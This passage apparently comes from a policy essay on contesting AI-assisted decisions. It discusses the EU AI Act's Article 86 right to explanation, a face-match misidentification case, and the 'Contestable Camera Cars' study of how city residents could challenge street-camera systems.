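Unlike the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions, this right still applies when a human makes the final choice. The explanation would have to cover the operator's review. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The legal text requires only an explanation and does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision.

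EU or national law can also make exceptions to the right, which applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published an argument that the right may have little practical effect because the GDPR's older right overshadows it.

Even the start date of Article 86 is uncertain in practice. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not change that date because it postponed only the Act's sections on high-risk systems, which do not include Article 86. But those sections contain the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk, and that rule does not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that there is nothing to explain until then. No court seems to have settled the question.

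Thompson's case shows what a useful explanation of a face match might contain: the photograph the software used, the score, the threshold, and who confirmed the match. But the photograph was of his brother, so a full explanation would have disclosed that the brother was on a police watchlist. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not bind British courts, but its solution would also work here. A regulator or judge would see the protected material and decide what to pass on, though this would take far longer than a stop in the street.

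### Contestable camera cars

Individual rights do little for people who never learn that an alert was raised about them. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues explored a more collective form of challenge in *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023). Cities use camera cars, which have a human driver and image sensors, to photograph their streets for AI software to analyse. The researchers made a video of an imaginary camera car designed so that residents could dispute what it did.

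The design came from a framework with five features: safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over automated decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools for outsiders to scrutinise the system. The design also lets residents influence the system's purpose and development, so they can object before it makes a decision about them.

The researchers showed the video to 17 civil servants who worked with AI in a large city in north-western Europe, and interviewed them about the obstacles. To participate, residents need time, skills and a channel that can lead to action, and those who come forward may not represent everyone the cameras film. The civil servants also wanted public challenges to connect with the city's existing democratic institutions. The city would need more staff, more expertise and more influence over its suppliers to respond to residents.

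These are informed opinions about a hypothetical system, and nobody asked residents whether they would use it. But the last concern matches events in France, where SNCF and RATP depended on a ministry or a supplier to change settings that their operators knew were wrong. A city that can't adjust its software can't act on a valid complaint about it from an operator or a member of the public.

One way to begin would be to publish a version of the operators' log in Cannes. If a city published the number of false alerts for each camera, residents could object to a bad camera without knowing whom it had flagged. This might also reduce the problem of representation, since the figures would include false alerts about people who never complain.
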